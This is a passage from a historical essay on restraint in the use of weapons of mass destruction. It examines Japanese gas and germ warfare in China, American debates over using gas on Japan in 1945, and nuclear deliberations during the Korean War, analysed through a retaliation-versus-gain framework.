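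The gas attack at Yichang, a river port west of Wuhan, is better documented. In October 1941 Chinese troops broke through the ring of Japanese strong points around the town, and the Japanese responded with gas shells and bombs. The American military attaché at first found the reports vague and unreliable, but military intelligence in Washington later judged a report by Jack Belden, an American correspondent, to be essentially accurate. Belden had not seen the attack, but he had visited the front, observed casualties and talked to Red Cross doctors and to soldiers who had fought there. Washington's chemical experts concluded from his account that the agent was lewisite. An American chemical officer later investigated, confirmed mustard and tear gas, and thought lewisite possible. Grunden gives 1,600 casualties, 600 of them dead. The historians Awaya Kentarō and Yoshimi Yoshiaki concluded from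 Japanese army papers that only the last-minute use of gas saved the garrison from a disastrous defeat. In the inequality, the gain g was about as large as it could be, and the enemy's chance p of retaliating in kind was nil.

The totals for the whole war vary widely:

| Count | Uses of gas | Casualties | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese government, announced by November 1941 | 876 | not given | not given |
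| Nationalist government, 1946 | 1,312 | 36,968 | 2,086 |
| Chi Hsueh-jen, 1991 | 2,091 | about 80,000 | about 6,000 among regular troops |

American intelligence officers in 1941 saw no way to check the first figure. The second covers mainly the Nationalist government's regular troops. If 600 men died at Yichang alone, that would be more than a quarter of the gas deaths it counts, which suggests that the total is too low, the Yichang figure too high, or both. Chi, whose history the People's Liberation Army published, added army telegrams and accounts by Japanese prisoners, and included attacks on Communist guerrillas. Wakabayashi notes in *Research Notes on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare in China* that the book also supported China's demand that Japan clear up its abandoned shells. Awaya nevertheless considered the book highly reliable because it agreed with Japanese army sources on many points.

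By Chi's count, attacks on regular troops caused about 28 casualties each, while attacks on guerrillas, who had less protection and many of whom were villagers, caused about 78. Among the 671 attacks for which he could identify the agent, the Japanese used mustard or another lethal gas in only 125. But Awaya argues that they often used irritants to disable soldiers long enough to kill them with bayonets or bullets. According to an army training document of April 1939, some Chinese soldiers also suffocated after pressing their faces into the ground to escape the smoke.

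### The germ attacks

Japan also attacked Chinese cities with disease. The army's main biological warfare organisation, Unit 731, worked in Japanese-occupied Manchuria under the doctor Ishii Shirō and experimented on prisoners, many of whom died. Bix writes that Hirohito sanctioned the first experimental use of germ weapons in China in 1940, although no surviving document directly links him to it, and that the attacks continued until 1942. Plague broke out in the coastal city of Ningbo after an attack in October 1940, and in Changde, in the interior, after another in November 1941. In 1942 the army spread disease over a wider area of Zhejiang and Jiangxi provinces.

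The death toll from the biological attacks is far more uncertain than the toll from gas. Wartime Chinese accusations concerned a few cities and hundreds of deaths. Later Chinese estimates run to the tens or hundreds of thousands, largely because they include epidemics that continued after the attacks. Ishii had intended the outbreaks to look natural, and plague already occurred naturally in parts of southern China, so nobody can cleanly separate the deaths he caused from the rest. The best chance to do so came in the spring of 1946, when the American prosecutor David Nelson Sutton went to China. He interviewed doctors who had reported on the outbreaks, but none had seen an attack, and he had no mandate to investigate in the field among the survivors.

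The germ attacks brought Japan little military gain. They terrorised thousands of people, but most of the targets were small cities away from the main fighting, and the attacks decided no campaign. In 1942 the disease also struck Japanese troops who moved through the affected area. An emergency like the one at Yichang cannot explain such attacks. An experiment of doubtful use is worth making only when there is almost nothing to lose, and the Japanese army evidently thought this was true of germ warfare against China.

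### Orders to hold back

In July 1941, a year after the emperor had approved the use of gas in South China, the army moved into the southern part of neighbouring French Indochina. General Sugiyama Hajime, by then chief of the army general staff, issued a directive explicitly prohibiting its use there.

Bix presumes that Tokyo banned gas in its 1941 occupation of southern Indochina because it did not want gas used against Western nations that could retaliate in kind. The French garrison posed little threat, because Germany had defeated France the year before. But the British in Malaya and the Americans in the Philippines were close by, and Japan had reason not to provoke them. Japan also gave up little by banning gas, since it occupied the territory under an agreement with the French authorities and expected little fighting. The directive is therefore strong evidence that Tokyo feared retaliation,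 but weaker evidence that this fear kept it from using gas it would otherwise have used.

When Japan attacked the Western powers in December 1941, the army ordered its field commanders not to use gas against them. Known exceptions are few. Doglia mentions the use of tear gas against British troops in February 1942. On Guadalcanal, Japanese soldiers used toxic smoke against Americans on 23 and 28 January 1943, which Grunden attributes to a few desperate men acting without a plan. The historian Yuki Tanaka has charged that the Japanese tested poisons on prisoners of war, including Americans, according to the Associated Press' *Report Alleges Chemical Arms Atrocities by Japan in WWII*. If so, the restraint shown to armies that could retaliate did not extend to their captured soldiers.

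As American forces closed in on the Mariana Islands in 1944, the Japanese general staff wanted to use gas. Tōjō Hideki, who was prime minister, war minister and, from February, chief of the general staff, told the Americans in 1946 that he had forbidden it. He said that Japan had legal commitments, could never match American gas production, and had crowded cities that were vulnerable to air attack.

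Tōjō had a strong motive to put the law first, since he was about to stand trial. His legal scruple is also hard to believe because he approved the use of irritant gas in China and defended it on the grounds that police forces used tear gas. His other two reasons have better support. Chicago Boyz, a weblog, reproduces an American army document on orders that Japanese troops on the Philippine island of Leyte received in July 1944. The orders forbade using gas, including "special smokes", without a special order, so as to give the Allies no excuse for retaliation. Japanese officers wrote them for their own troops during the war, so they were not meant to sway American judges.

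The army went further that summer and recalled gas munitions from front-line troops. It feared that Germany, losing in Europe, might use gas and provoke the Allies to retaliate against Japan too, and that an isolated Japanese unit might start a gas war on its own. It was even prepared to ignore small-scale Allied use. A year later, as it prepared to defend Japan against invasion, it considered using gas on the beaches but rejected the idea because its stocks were too small and its air force had nearly ceased to exist. It had distributed close to ten million masks to civilians, but the country had only four public gas shelters.

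Japan also refrained from using chemical and biological weapons against the American mainland. From 1944, workers on Ōkunoshima made balloon bombs that carried incendiaries across the Pacific. American investigators found no evidence that Japan meant the balloons to carry disease, though they did not rule it out.

### Did Roosevelt's warnings change anything?

In June 1942 President Roosevelt announced that if Japan persisted in using gas against China or any other ally, the United States would treat this as an attack on itself, and "retaliation in kind and in full measure will be meted out". In 1943 he extended the warning to all the Axis powers and added that the United States would not use gas first. The warnings are a useful test because the first promised China the protection it lacked. If Tokyo had believed them, it should have seen a higher chance p of retaliation for attacks on the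 Chinese as well.

Roosevelt's warnings probably strengthened Japan's restraint towards American troops, but they cannot have created it, since Sugiyama's directive and the orders of December 1941 came earlier. Tōjō said that the president's statement "strengthened my own ideas". Major General Akiyama Kinsei, a former head of the army's gas school, also thought the threat had probably kept gas warfare from spreading across the Pacific. The American chemical staff concluded that Roosevelt's warning and his promise not to use gas first had given the Japanese "great comfort".

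The warnings did little at first to protect the Chinese. Grunden finds that Japanese use of vomiting and blister agents in China increased from 1942 through 1943. The United States did not then have enough gas in the Pacific to carry out its threat on a large scale, and it did not retaliate. In 1942, however, the Japanese army's gas school stopped its offensive training, and most offensive chemical units disbanded or changed their role. School officials attributed this to the emperor's worry that troops might use gas without authorization. Tighter control in Tokyo could have coincided with heavier use in China if the army was trying to prevent accidental use against the Americans while it continued to use gas against the Chinese.

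Grunden suggests that Roosevelt's second warning may have led to a wider reduction in China, and Doglia credits both warnings for the general staff's ban on all chemical shells on 15 July 1944. That ban came 25 months after the first warning. By then American troops had landed in the Marianas, from which bombers could reach Japan, and Germany was in retreat. These events made retaliation practicable, which the warnings had not done. Even after the ban, according to Hata and Tōjō, permission to use tear and sneezing gas in China stayed in force until late 1944 at least, and Chinese sources allege attacks until May 1945.

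### Other differences between the two wars

Chinese soldiers had very poor protection against gas, and the Japanese knew it. In October 1937 the Japanese army set up a field laboratory in Shanghai to assess how prepared the Chinese were for chemical warfare. Its 1939 training document noted that Chinese troops had too few masks, that these were of poor quality, and that the men did not know how to use them. Hata recalled that troops without masks would "break and run" as soon as they met sneezing gas. Some Chinese units made do with charcoal or pebbles wrapped in cloth. The Americans had proper equipment, so gas would have achieved less against them.

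Terrain also made gas less useful in the Pacific. Grunden observes that the Japanese used gas mostly while attacking in open country, whereas in the Pacific they were soon defending small islands at close quarters. Masks and terrain do not fully explain the contrast, however, because the general staff wanted to use gas in the Marianas. At least some senior officers therefore thought it would help despite both. In that campaign, the retaliation term in the inequality, rather than a small g, probably explains why Japan did not use gas.

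Japanese contempt for the Chinese is harder to separate from China's weakness as an explanation. According to Historydraft's summary of the historian Akira Fujiwara, Japan called the war an "incident", and the emperor, unlike his predecessors in earlier wars, did not tell his troops to observe international law. Doglia writes that Tōjō opposed lethal gas specifically against non-Asian opponents. Contempt may have made the decision easier, but the enemies Japanese leaders despised most were also the least able to harm Japan. No Asian opponent of Japan had gas of its own, so we cannot tell from the record how Tokyo would have treated one that did. Tōjō's stated reasons concerned factories and bombers, the Leyte orders concerned retaliation, and race appears in neither.

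The law explains almost nothing about the contrast between Japan's conduct in China and in the Pacific. Japan signed the Geneva Protocol but ratified it only in 1970, so the Protocol did not bind it as a treaty towards anyone during the war. Japan had ratified the Hague convention of 1907, which forbade poison and applied equally in China and the Pacific. The generals argued in their defence that the treaties did not cover "special smoke". General Kawabe Masakazu, a former chief of staff in central China, offered this as his private opinion. If the army had really relied on that reading, it could have used the smoke against Americans too, but it told the garrison on Leyte to hold back the smoke as well.

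Japan's industrial weakness mattered mostly because it made retaliation more frightening. By Doglia's estimate, Japan produced about a twentieth as much gas as the United States, a tenth as much as Germany and a fifth as much as Britain. It had 900,000 gas masks for an army of 2.25 million. A shortage of gas could explain why Japan never planned a large gas offensive in the Pacific, but not a complete ban, because a stock large enough for some 2,000 attacks in China would have been enough for local use on an island. In the inequality, the gap in production raises L, the harm from retaliation, so it is part of the reciprocity account.

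The Japanese case therefore supports the narrow version of that account better than the Italian case does. But Japan might have used less gas in China if the Chinese had been better protected, even if they had no means of retaliating.

### Silence in Tokyo

Outside powers knew a good deal about the attacks as they happened. In November 1941 American military intelligence circulated a file on Japanese gas to the president, the secretary of war and the State Department. Wakabayashi finds the lack of concern striking because Washington was already punishing Japan for other acts in China. Bix notes that Washington had embargoed aircraft parts over the bombing of Chongqing. It imposed no comparable penalty for gas, and Roosevelt made his threat only once the United States was at war.

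The trial of Japan's leaders, which opened in Tokyo in May 1946, was a second chance to punish Japan's use of these weapons. Colonel Thomas Morrow, an American prosecutor, had gone to China with Sutton and brought back witnesses, medical evidence and records of the attacks. The prosecutors' draft brief of 13 May listed "the outlawed use of poison gas" among Japan's crimes. A revised brief eleven days later omitted nearly all of this evidence and instead included arguments from the interviews with Tōjō and Hata, who maintained that the army had used gas only in emergencies, and mostly the milder kinds. The brief added that gas accounted for a small share of China's more than 3.8 million casualties, and that Americans used tear gas in labour disputes. It also repeated Tōjō's retort about the atomic bomb, which the defence could have raised in court.

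The US Chemical Warfare Service, which had conducted those interviews, had its own reason to keep gas out of the indictment, because a conviction would have made it harder to develop such weapons at home. Wakabayashi writes that Morrow did present the issue for two days in August 1946, but his superiors then abruptly sent him back to the United States, and no one raised it at the trial again.

The Tokyo prosecutors never brought charges over the germ attacks. Sutton had reported in April that the evidence was insufficient, while American intelligence officers were already interviewing Ishii and his staff. The United States later gave them immunity from prosecution in return for their data. The Soviet Union tried twelve Japanese servicemen for biological warfare in 1949, but Western governments dismissed the trial as propaganda.

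The court sentenced seven of the defendants, including Tōjō, to hang for other crimes, but it punished no one for using gas or germs. The evasions of 1946 show that Japanese leaders had expected such a charge to be dangerous, and a later government could conclude from the outcome that it was not. Ishii even benefited from the breach, because he could offer the results of his experiments, which should have convicted him, in exchange for immunity.

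## The American decision not to use gas on Japan, 1943–45

In the summer of 1945 several American generals wanted to use gas against Japan, which had little means of retaliating in kind. The United States had produced about 135,000 tons of chemical agents and Japan about 7,500, and Japan no longer had the air power to strike beyond its home islands. If reciprocity explains restraint, the United States should have used gas, but it ended the war without doing so. Until 8 May 1945, however, it was also fighting Germany, which had large stocks of gas and could attack Britain with it, so the months before and after the German surrender need to be considered separately.

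### Why neither side used gas in Europe

Germany had produced about 70,000 tons of chemical agents and Britain about 40,000, yet neither used gas in battle. Historians usually attribute this to mutual threats, an aversion to gas reinforced by law, and a lack of preparation.

In May 1942 the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, feared that Germany would use gas against the Soviet Union and publicly warned Hitler that Britain would retaliate against German cities. The historian Barton Bernstein, in "Why We Didn't Use Poison Gas in World War II" (*American Heritage*, 1985), thinks Hitler probably held back because he feared retaliation and remembered being gassed in 1918. An American army expert concluded after the war that German use of gas at the Normandy landings of June 1944 could have delayed the invasion by six months.

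Fear of retaliation restrained Britain too. After German flying bombs killed some 2,700 people in the summer of 1944, Churchill asked his military advisers for a "cold-blooded calculation" of whether using gas would benefit Britain. He said he would use it only if it was a matter of life or death or would shorten the war by a year. The advisers answered that gas would take aircraft away from more effective bombing, would not be decisive, and would probably bring devastating retaliation on England. Churchill reluctantly accepted their advice.

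Allied leaders differed in their aversion to gas. Churchill thought it "absurd to consider morality" on the subject when, he said, everybody had behaved the same way in the last war. Documents that The Herald, a Scottish newspaper, found in the British archives show that he was ready to use gas on any German force that landed in Britain, despite the Geneva Protocol. Roosevelt regarded gas as immoral. Soon after the attack on Pearl Harbor his secretary of state, Cordell Hull, proposed that the United States promise to observe the Protocol, and the navy secretary, Frank Knox, agreed. The secretary of war, Henry Stimson, objected that "the only deterrent is fear of our retaliation", and wanted to say nothing. His memorandum, which explained why enemies would hold back, is among the plainest statements of the reciprocity account by any official of the period.

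The law constrained the Americans less than the British. Moon (1996), in *United States Chemical Warfare Policy in World War II*, attributes the Senate's failure to ratify the Protocol to a campaign by the army's Chemical Warfare Service, the American Chemical Society and veterans' groups. Britain had ratified it, and shortly before the Normandy landings its military chiefs worried that General Eisenhower's use of white phosphorus might count as a breach. Phosphorus was legal for making smoke and starting fires but perhaps not as a weapon against troops. The chiefs feared that a breach might lead Germany to retaliate with gas. Eisenhower refused to change his plans.

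Lack of preparation better explains why gas went unused early in the war than why it went unused later. A wartime New Republic article, *Poison Gas in War*, argued that mustard gas would have slowed Germany's own advance, and that Germany lacked the control of the air it needed to use gas on England. The defeated countries of western Europe may not have been equipped for a gas war. By 1944 the main belligerents had large stocks of gas. The US Army's official history, *The Chemical Warfare Service* (Kleber and Birdsell, 1966), calls it a great paradox that gas was part of America's fighting in the First World War, for which the country was unprepared, but not in the Second, for which it was ready.

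Germany murdered Jews, who could not retaliate, with gas in its extermination camps, but did not use gas on Allied soldiers. The Hebrew Committee of National Liberation, whose campaign is the subject of *Pressing at the Limits*, challenged Allied policy on this point, and petitioners asked Roosevelt to threaten to use gas on Germany unless the killing stopped. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, decided that the matter was outside their responsibility. Fear of retaliation can explain why Germany did not use gas on the Allied armies, but not why it set out to murder the Jews.

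### Roosevelt's pledge

On 8 June 1943, after reports that the Axis powers were preparing to use gas, Roosevelt promised that the United States would "under no circumstances resort to the use of such weapons" unless its enemies used them first. He said that "the general opinion of civilized mankind" had outlawed such weapons. According to the Evening Post's *German Repudiation* (1943), Berlin radio denied any plan to use gas and accused the "Anglo-Saxons" of creating an alibi for using banned weapons themselves.

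Read literally, Roosevelt's pledge not to use gas first did not bind him against Japan, because Japan had already used gas in China. In June 1942 he had even warned that the United States would retaliate for such attacks. Bernstein writes that Roosevelt and his advisers correctly attributed the reported attacks to local commanders, but Japanese orders that historians have since found show that Tokyo had authorised gas. Roosevelt therefore had a better excuse to use gas than he knew, but he did not look for one. Bernstein thinks his known opposition kept some military planners from seriously considering gas at all.

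The pledge faced its first serious challenge in December 1943. American forces had just lost more than 3,400 men, dead and wounded, in four days on the Pacific atoll of Tarawa. Major General William Porter, head of the Chemical Warfare Service, asked his superiors to begin using gas. He argued that American control of the air removed any danger of Japanese reprisals and that gas would save many American lives. The *New York Daily News* and the *Washington Times-Herald* agreed in an editorial. TIME's *Should the U.S. Use Gas?* reported that the editorial made sensitive citizens shudder. About three-quarters of Americans opposed using gas.

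Porter applied the reciprocity account correctly to Japan, but the army's Operations Division also had to consider Germany. Its chief, Major General Thomas Handy, replied that using gas in the Pacific might provoke the Germans to use it in Europe, and that nothing should give them an excuse to do so against the coming landings in France. He did not raise a moral objection. Admiral Ernest King, the chief of naval operations, held that no chemical agent was as effective as high explosive, pound for pound, and air force leaders had reached a similar conclusion.

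Fear of German gas also seems to have blocked the next proposal. After heavy American losses on Iwo Jima in February and March 1945, General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, wanted to use gas on Okinawa before American troops landed there. He later said it would have weakened the defenders enough for the troops to take the island "with little loss of life". By his account the chief obstacle was the British, who feared that Germany might turn to gas in its last weeks. No record survives of Marshall discussing the subject with Roosevelt, and Bernstein suspects that British fears stopped Marshall from raising it. Marshall could have been shifting the blame to an ally, but his account matches what Handy had written at the time.

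American restraint in the Pacific before May 1945 is weak evidence against the reciprocity account. Japan could not retaliate effectively, but Germany could have done so against Britain. The p in the inequality has to account for everyone who might retaliate on the victim's behalf. Moon argues more broadly that American gas policy reflected the alliance that controlled it.

### Marshall's proposal of 29 May

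Within weeks of Germany's surrender on 8 May 1945, General Joseph Stilwell, who had commanded American ground forces in China, recommended using gas in the invasion of Japan, saying that "we are not bound in any way not to use it". He thought the United States could avoid the stigma of gassing civilians by attacking only military targets.

Marshall put his own proposal to Stimson and the assistant secretary of war, John McCloy, on 29 May. Four days earlier the Joint Chiefs had approved a directive for Operation Olympic, the invasion of the southern Japanese island of Kyushu, and fighting continued on Okinawa. McCloy's minutes are the only record of the conversation. The government kept them secret until about two decades after Marshall died in 1959. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr 2005) lists them among the documents in a published collection.

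According to the minutes, Marshall wanted gas for Japanese soldiers who held out in the last pockets of resistance. He said it need not be the newest or most potent kind, only enough to "drench them and sicken them" until they stopped fighting. He called gas "no less inhumane than phosphorus and flame throwers" and said it need not be used on civilians. He expected trouble with public opinion but thought the government could handle it.

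Marshall still cared about moral limits. At the same meeting he urged that the first atomic bomb fall on a military target such as a naval base, and that the United States warn civilians before it struck any manufacturing area. He feared the "opprobrium" that careless use of the bomb would bring. Bernstein (2015) finds that Stimson and McCloy showed no interest in his idea about gas and seemed uneasy with it. If Bernstein's earlier article is right, McCloy soon became more sympathetic and argued for reconsidering the policy because the public might demand gas as casualties rose.

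### The plans of June 1945

At Marshall's request, officers in the Operations Division made the case for gas early in June, arguing that it would save American lives and that Britain no longer feared German retaliation. They admitted a serious danger that Japan would retaliate against civilians, especially in China, Manchuria and Korea, though "only to a limited extent". They also conceded that American use would weaken moral restraints on gas everywhere, but thought this made no practical difference because they expected any future enemy to use chemical and biological weapons on the United States on the first day of a war.

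Japan had large forces on the mainland and could have retaliated there, which qualifies the claim that nobody could retaliate. But the loss would have fallen on Chinese, Korean and Manchurian civilians, so it counts toward L in the inequality only as far as Washington cared about them. The officers who raised the danger did not think it decisive. They suggested that President Truman, who had succeeded Roosevelt in April, discuss the matter with Stalin at the coming Potsdam conference and then with the Chinese leader, Chiang Kai-shek.

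In June, Chemical Warfare Service staff completed a study of gas in Operation Olympic that went much further than Marshall's plan for caves and bunkers. Paul Rogers describes the study in openDemocracy's *By any means necessary*, drawing on the historians Norman Polmar and Thomas Allen. It called for attacks on Japanese cities to begin fifteen days before the landing, as well as attacks on the defending troops. It listed fifty urban and industrial targets and estimated that the attacks "might easily kill 5,000,000 people" and injure as many more.

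Rogers overstates the standing of the June 1945 study by calling it the American "Plan B" if the atomic bomb had failed. The Chemical Warfare Service, which wrote it, had been lobbying for gas since at least 1943, and Bernstein finds that the invasion plans did not depend on approval for gas. The study is better evidence of what officers were willing to put on paper. The service had called its April 1944 study of Japanese cities a plan for "retaliatory" attacks, but by June 1945 its staff were planning to use gas first.

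General Douglas MacArthur, the army's commander in the Pacific, saw "no reason why we should not use gas right now against Japan proper". No reply survives from King or from General Henry Arnold, the air force chief. Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff to Truman and previously to Roosevelt, was the only one of the president's top military advisers recorded as refusing. On 20 June he reminded Marshall that Roosevelt had categorically ruled out using gas first. In 1944 Leahy had told Roosevelt that gas and germ warfare would "violate every Christian ethic I have ever heard of".

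Historians disagree about whether the question reached Truman. Bernstein thinks Marshall apparently never raised it with him. Richard Frank, a historian of the Pacific war, writes in the National WWII Museum's *The Horribles* that Marshall sought Truman's approval in May and that Truman refused, citing Roosevelt's policy. The two men had at least one opportunity to discuss it on 18 June, two days before Leahy's reply, when they met with Leahy, Stimson and McCloy about the campaign against Japan (McFarland 1945, *Minutes of Meeting Held at the White House*). Bernstein's version fits a staff paper written for Potsdam, which recorded only that the chiefs had discussed gas "informally" and that any decision would have to come from the highest level. The staff would have had little reason to write this if Truman had already refused.

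### Dolan on clashing moral demands

The political scientist Thomas Dolan uses Marshall's proposal to explain how someone who accepts a weapons taboo can become ready to break it. *Unthinkable and Tragic* (Dolan 2013) draws on psychological research into protected values, which people refuse to trade for ordinary gains such as money. A taboo can hold when breaking it would bring only convenience or advantage, but Dolan argues that it can stop restraining an individual when it conflicts with a second moral demand. A commander who believes both that a decent country does not use gas and that he must not waste his soldiers' lives will break one of these rules whatever he does.

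Marshall's later words fit this reading. In a 1957 interview with his biographer (Pogue 1957, *Interview with General Marshall*), he said he had sent Roosevelt a coloured chart of American casualties every few days because "you get hardened to these things". When he defended the atomic bomb, he spoke of the need to save American lives. However, he was speaking twelve years after the event, and not about gas.

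Marshall's words in May 1945 allow another interpretation. If he saw gas as no worse than a flamethrower, he faced no painful choice between two duties. But he also ruled out the most potent agents, limited the targets to soldiers who refused to surrender and worried about public opinion, which suggests that the ban still mattered to him. The clash of duties is also hard to separate from military advantage, because the fighting on Iwo Jima and Okinawa made the duty to save lives more pressing and also raised g, the military gain from gas.

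Dolan adds that whether a state breaks a taboo may depend on how many other leaders, and how much of society, see the same conflict. This helps explain why Marshall's readiness to use gas did not become policy. MacArthur and Stilwell wanted to use it, but Leahy saw no conflict that could excuse it, and Stimson did not take up the idea.

### What the public thought

In March 1945 Gallup asked Americans whether, "if it would shorten the war in the Pacific", they would "approve or disapprove of using poison gas against Japanese". Sixty-five per cent disapproved. According to the National WWII Museum, disapproval was 75 per cent in September 1944 and 54 per cent in June 1945, after the battle for Okinawa.

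Respondents had to assume that gas would shorten the war, and the question did not mention retaliation. Nearly two-thirds still rejected it, at a time when newspapers were printing long casualty lists and hatred of the Japanese was intense. The museum notes that some of them feared retaliation in kind anyway, while others thought gas inhuman or damaging to the country's reputation, so the figure reflects both the taboo and the fear on which the reciprocity account relies. Disapproval fell by ten points in the six months to March and by eleven more in the next three. Another fall of that size would have left opponents of gas in a minority before the landing on Kyushu, which the army planned for November.

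### What held Washington back after May

With Germany beaten, p was small, so the inequality depended on whether c, the other costs of breaking the ban, exceeded g. The documents show several of these costs. Reversing Roosevelt's public pledge would have damaged American prestige. Inventing an excuse would have been risky, and a secret army report warned that the government probably could not hide "a framed incident" for long. The officers planning for Potsdam expected that allies might object. Leahy's refusal and the polls show that moral aversion still had some influence.

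Aversion to killing Japanese civilians cannot have been the main restraint. American firebombing killed about 80,000 people in Tokyo in March 1945, and the United States used atomic bombs in August. Leaders who accepted those deaths but hesitated to use gas in caves were treating gas as illegitimate because of the kind of weapon it was, as the taboo account predicts. Some objections were practical. When planners proposed destroying Japan's rice crop with a chemical, which Frank thinks could have killed millions, critics replied that it would come too late to help the invasion and that the occupying army might need the food.

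The strongest rival explanation is that gas offered little military advantage. Even Marshall called it useful but not necessary, and the army already had flamethrowers for bunkers and caves. The navy and the air force preferred bombing, and the navy also favored a blockade. But Marshall, MacArthur and Stilwell, who would have had to fight without gas, all thought it would save American lives. A reader of Bernstein's article objected that gas was difficult to use in practice. Bernstein, in *Poison Gas*, replied that Marshall and MacArthur did not seem troubled by such problems, perhaps because they meant to drop it from the air well before American troops attacked.

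The timing weakens this case as evidence of restraint. Organised resistance on Okinawa ended on 22 June, about six weeks after Germany's surrender, and the next major landing was planned for more than four months later. Truman could leave the question of gas undecided through July without the delay causing more American deaths. The United States did refrain from using gas for three months when Japan could hardly have retaliated in kind, but for half of that time it had little urgent need for the weapon.

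### Whether the ban would have survived an invasion

In late July and early August American codebreakers discovered that Japan was massing troops on Kyushu, where the Americans planned to land. Frank thinks that heavy losses there might have led the Americans to reconsider using gas, and that they might have used it more widely than Marshall proposed. Bernstein also thinks that Truman, who was less personally committed to the ban than Roosevelt, might have agreed to use gas if the war had lasted into the winter. By then Truman had already used the atomic bomb, which he later called "far worse than gas or biological warfare", so he would have found it harder to refuse gas on principle.

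The gas ban might also have held on Kyushu because the atomic bomb, a more destructive weapon that no treaty mentioned, removed the need for gas. Marshall told Pogue that he had expected nine more bombs, most of them in time for the first landing, and had thought of assigning three to each of the three invading corps. Frank cites a transcript from the time in which the estimate was seven by 1 November. Marshall's staff were planning to use these bombs against the same defenders he had wanted to use gas against in May.

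## Nuclear weapons and states that had none, 1945 to the present

When American aircraft destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and Nagasaki three days later, Japan had no atomic bomb and no ally that could use one on its behalf. The bombs immediately killed an estimated 70,000 to 80,000 people in Hiroshima and 35,000 to 40,000 in Nagasaki, according to *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005). No treaty mentioned the new weapon, and most American leaders saw it as a continuation of the bombing that had already burned Tokyo. About 86 per cent of Americans surveyed soon after the war approved of the use of the bomb.

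Both the reciprocity account and the taboo account predict an attack on a country in Japan's position, the latter because no taboo on the bomb yet existed. Hiroshima is therefore not evidence that a ban fails to protect the weak, but it does show that a democratic government would use a terrible new weapon on cities when no ban or taboo set it apart from other weapons.

Truman's conduct afterwards is harder to interpret. On 10 August he halted further atomic attacks and told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was "too horrible". Fear of an atomic reply cannot explain the order, because Japan still could not retaliate. But Japan had offered to surrender that morning, and the next bomb would not have been ready for about a week, so he gave up little by halting. When the surrender stalled, he told British visitors on 14 August that he might have to bomb Tokyo.

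The gas ban shaped American thinking about the bomb from the start. In June 1945 atomic scientists argued in the Franck report that public opinion might one day make the bomb as unusable as gas. When reports of radiation deaths came out of Japan, the War Department tried to play them down. Tannenwald thinks officials feared people would class the bomb with poison gas. If she is right, they expected the comparison to restrict how the United States could use the bomb.

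### The years of near-monopoly

From 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, no state could have retaliated against the United States in kind, and the American lead remained overwhelming for several years afterward. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), a book on American decisions, Tannenwald treats these years as a problem for the view that fear of retaliation explains the absence of nuclear war.

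The example is less persuasive because the United States had only about fifty bombs in the middle of 1948 and fought no major war between 1945 and 1950, so it had few occasions to use them. The Soviet Union could also have retaliated seriously against an American attack, though not in kind, by marching its army into Western Europe. In a 1948 draft on atomic warfare, staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president on war and foreign policy, described the bomb as the main counterbalance to that threat.

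Truman still treated the bomb as a special case. He gave custody of it to a civilian commission in 1946 and kept sole authority over its use. In 1948 a United Nations commission made a similar distinction by grouping atomic, radioactive, chemical and biological arms as "weapons of mass destruction".

### Korea

North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and Chinese armies joined the war that autumn. Neither country had nuclear weapons, but their Soviet ally now did. On 30 November, two days after General MacArthur announced that he faced "an entirely new war", Truman told reporters that the United States was considering using the bomb. Within hours the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, asked to visit Washington. State Department officials preparing for the talks advised stressing that the United States did not want to use the bomb and expected to act in agreement with the British.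 The University of Toronto's *Korea and the Atomic Bomb* (1950) summarises a memorandum of 3 December in which Canadian diplomats warned that using the bomb in Korea would strain alliances and waste the "ultimate strategic weapon" on a secondary theatre.

Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in January 1953, was more willing to use atomic weapons. The minutes of the National Security Council (1953) for 11 February record that Eisenhower himself suggested using tactical atomic weapons, smaller ones meant for the battlefield, against Chinese and North Korean troops massed around Kaesong. General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unwise to raise the idea with allies yet. The secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, spoke of the moral problem as an obstacle to remove, and wanted to break down the "false distinction" between atomic and other weapons, which he blamed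 on Soviet propaganda. Eisenhower remarked that allies who objected could be asked to send three or more divisions instead.

Several generals doubted that atomic weapons would be effective. In late March, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of the Substance of Discussion*, the army chief of staff, General J. Lawton Collins, told diplomats that the enemy was deeply dug in along 150 miles of front. Recent tests had shown that well-entrenched men could survive close to an explosion. Collins added that the Americans' own ports at Pusan and Inchon, and any fleet landing troops, were far better atomic targets. Paul Nitze, who led the State Department side, said there was "no unshakeable policy barrier" to use. His objections were practical: a disappointing result would make the whole stockpile look less frightening, allies would be angry, and the Soviet Union might retaliate in kind.

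Eisenhower conceded on 31 March that Korea offered few good targets, but he thought using atomic weapons would be worthwhile if it brought a substantial victory. One of his civilian consultants, Deane Malott, urged him to use "a couple". The president answered that the effect on allies would be very serious, because they expected to be the battleground in any atomic war between the United States and the Soviet Union. According to the National Security Council minutes, he and Dulles agreed that the "tabu" around atomic weapons would have to be destroyed. Dulles admitted that world opinion ruled out their use for the time being.

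By May the discussion had moved to a wider war. On 13 May the military told the president that no operation outside Korea could succeed without atomic weapons, and that it would need them in considerable numbers. Eisenhower thought they might also be cheaper than conventional shells against the dugouts in Korea. Walter Bedell Smith, standing in for Dulles, warned the National Security Council that NATO would probably "fall to pieces temporarily", although a quick victory would bring the allies back. A week later the Joint Chiefs recommended attacking beyond Korea with atomic weapons. Eisenhower's "one great anxiety" was that Soviet aircraft would bomb Japan's almost defenceless cities. The National Security Council adopted the plan "as a general guide" in case conditions required stronger action.

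The armistice of 27 July 1953 came before the president had to decide whether to use the bomb. The minutes show that the government had chosen a plan to use it but hoped not to need to. The Joint Chiefs kept atomic attacks on China in their plans for a renewed war, and in December Dulles told the National Security Council that the British and French still put up "very stubborn resistance" to using the bomb automatically, even if the Communists reopened the fighting.

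Nobody at these meetings argued that an atomic attack on the Chinese would be wrong. The main objections were that the targets were poor, that allies would be angry and that the Soviet Union might intervene. America's allies opposed using the bomb partly because they feared that Soviet bombs would fall on them. China could not retaliate in kind, but p in the inequality was above zero because the Soviet Union might have done so on China's behalf.

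### Dien Bien Phu and the Taiwan Strait

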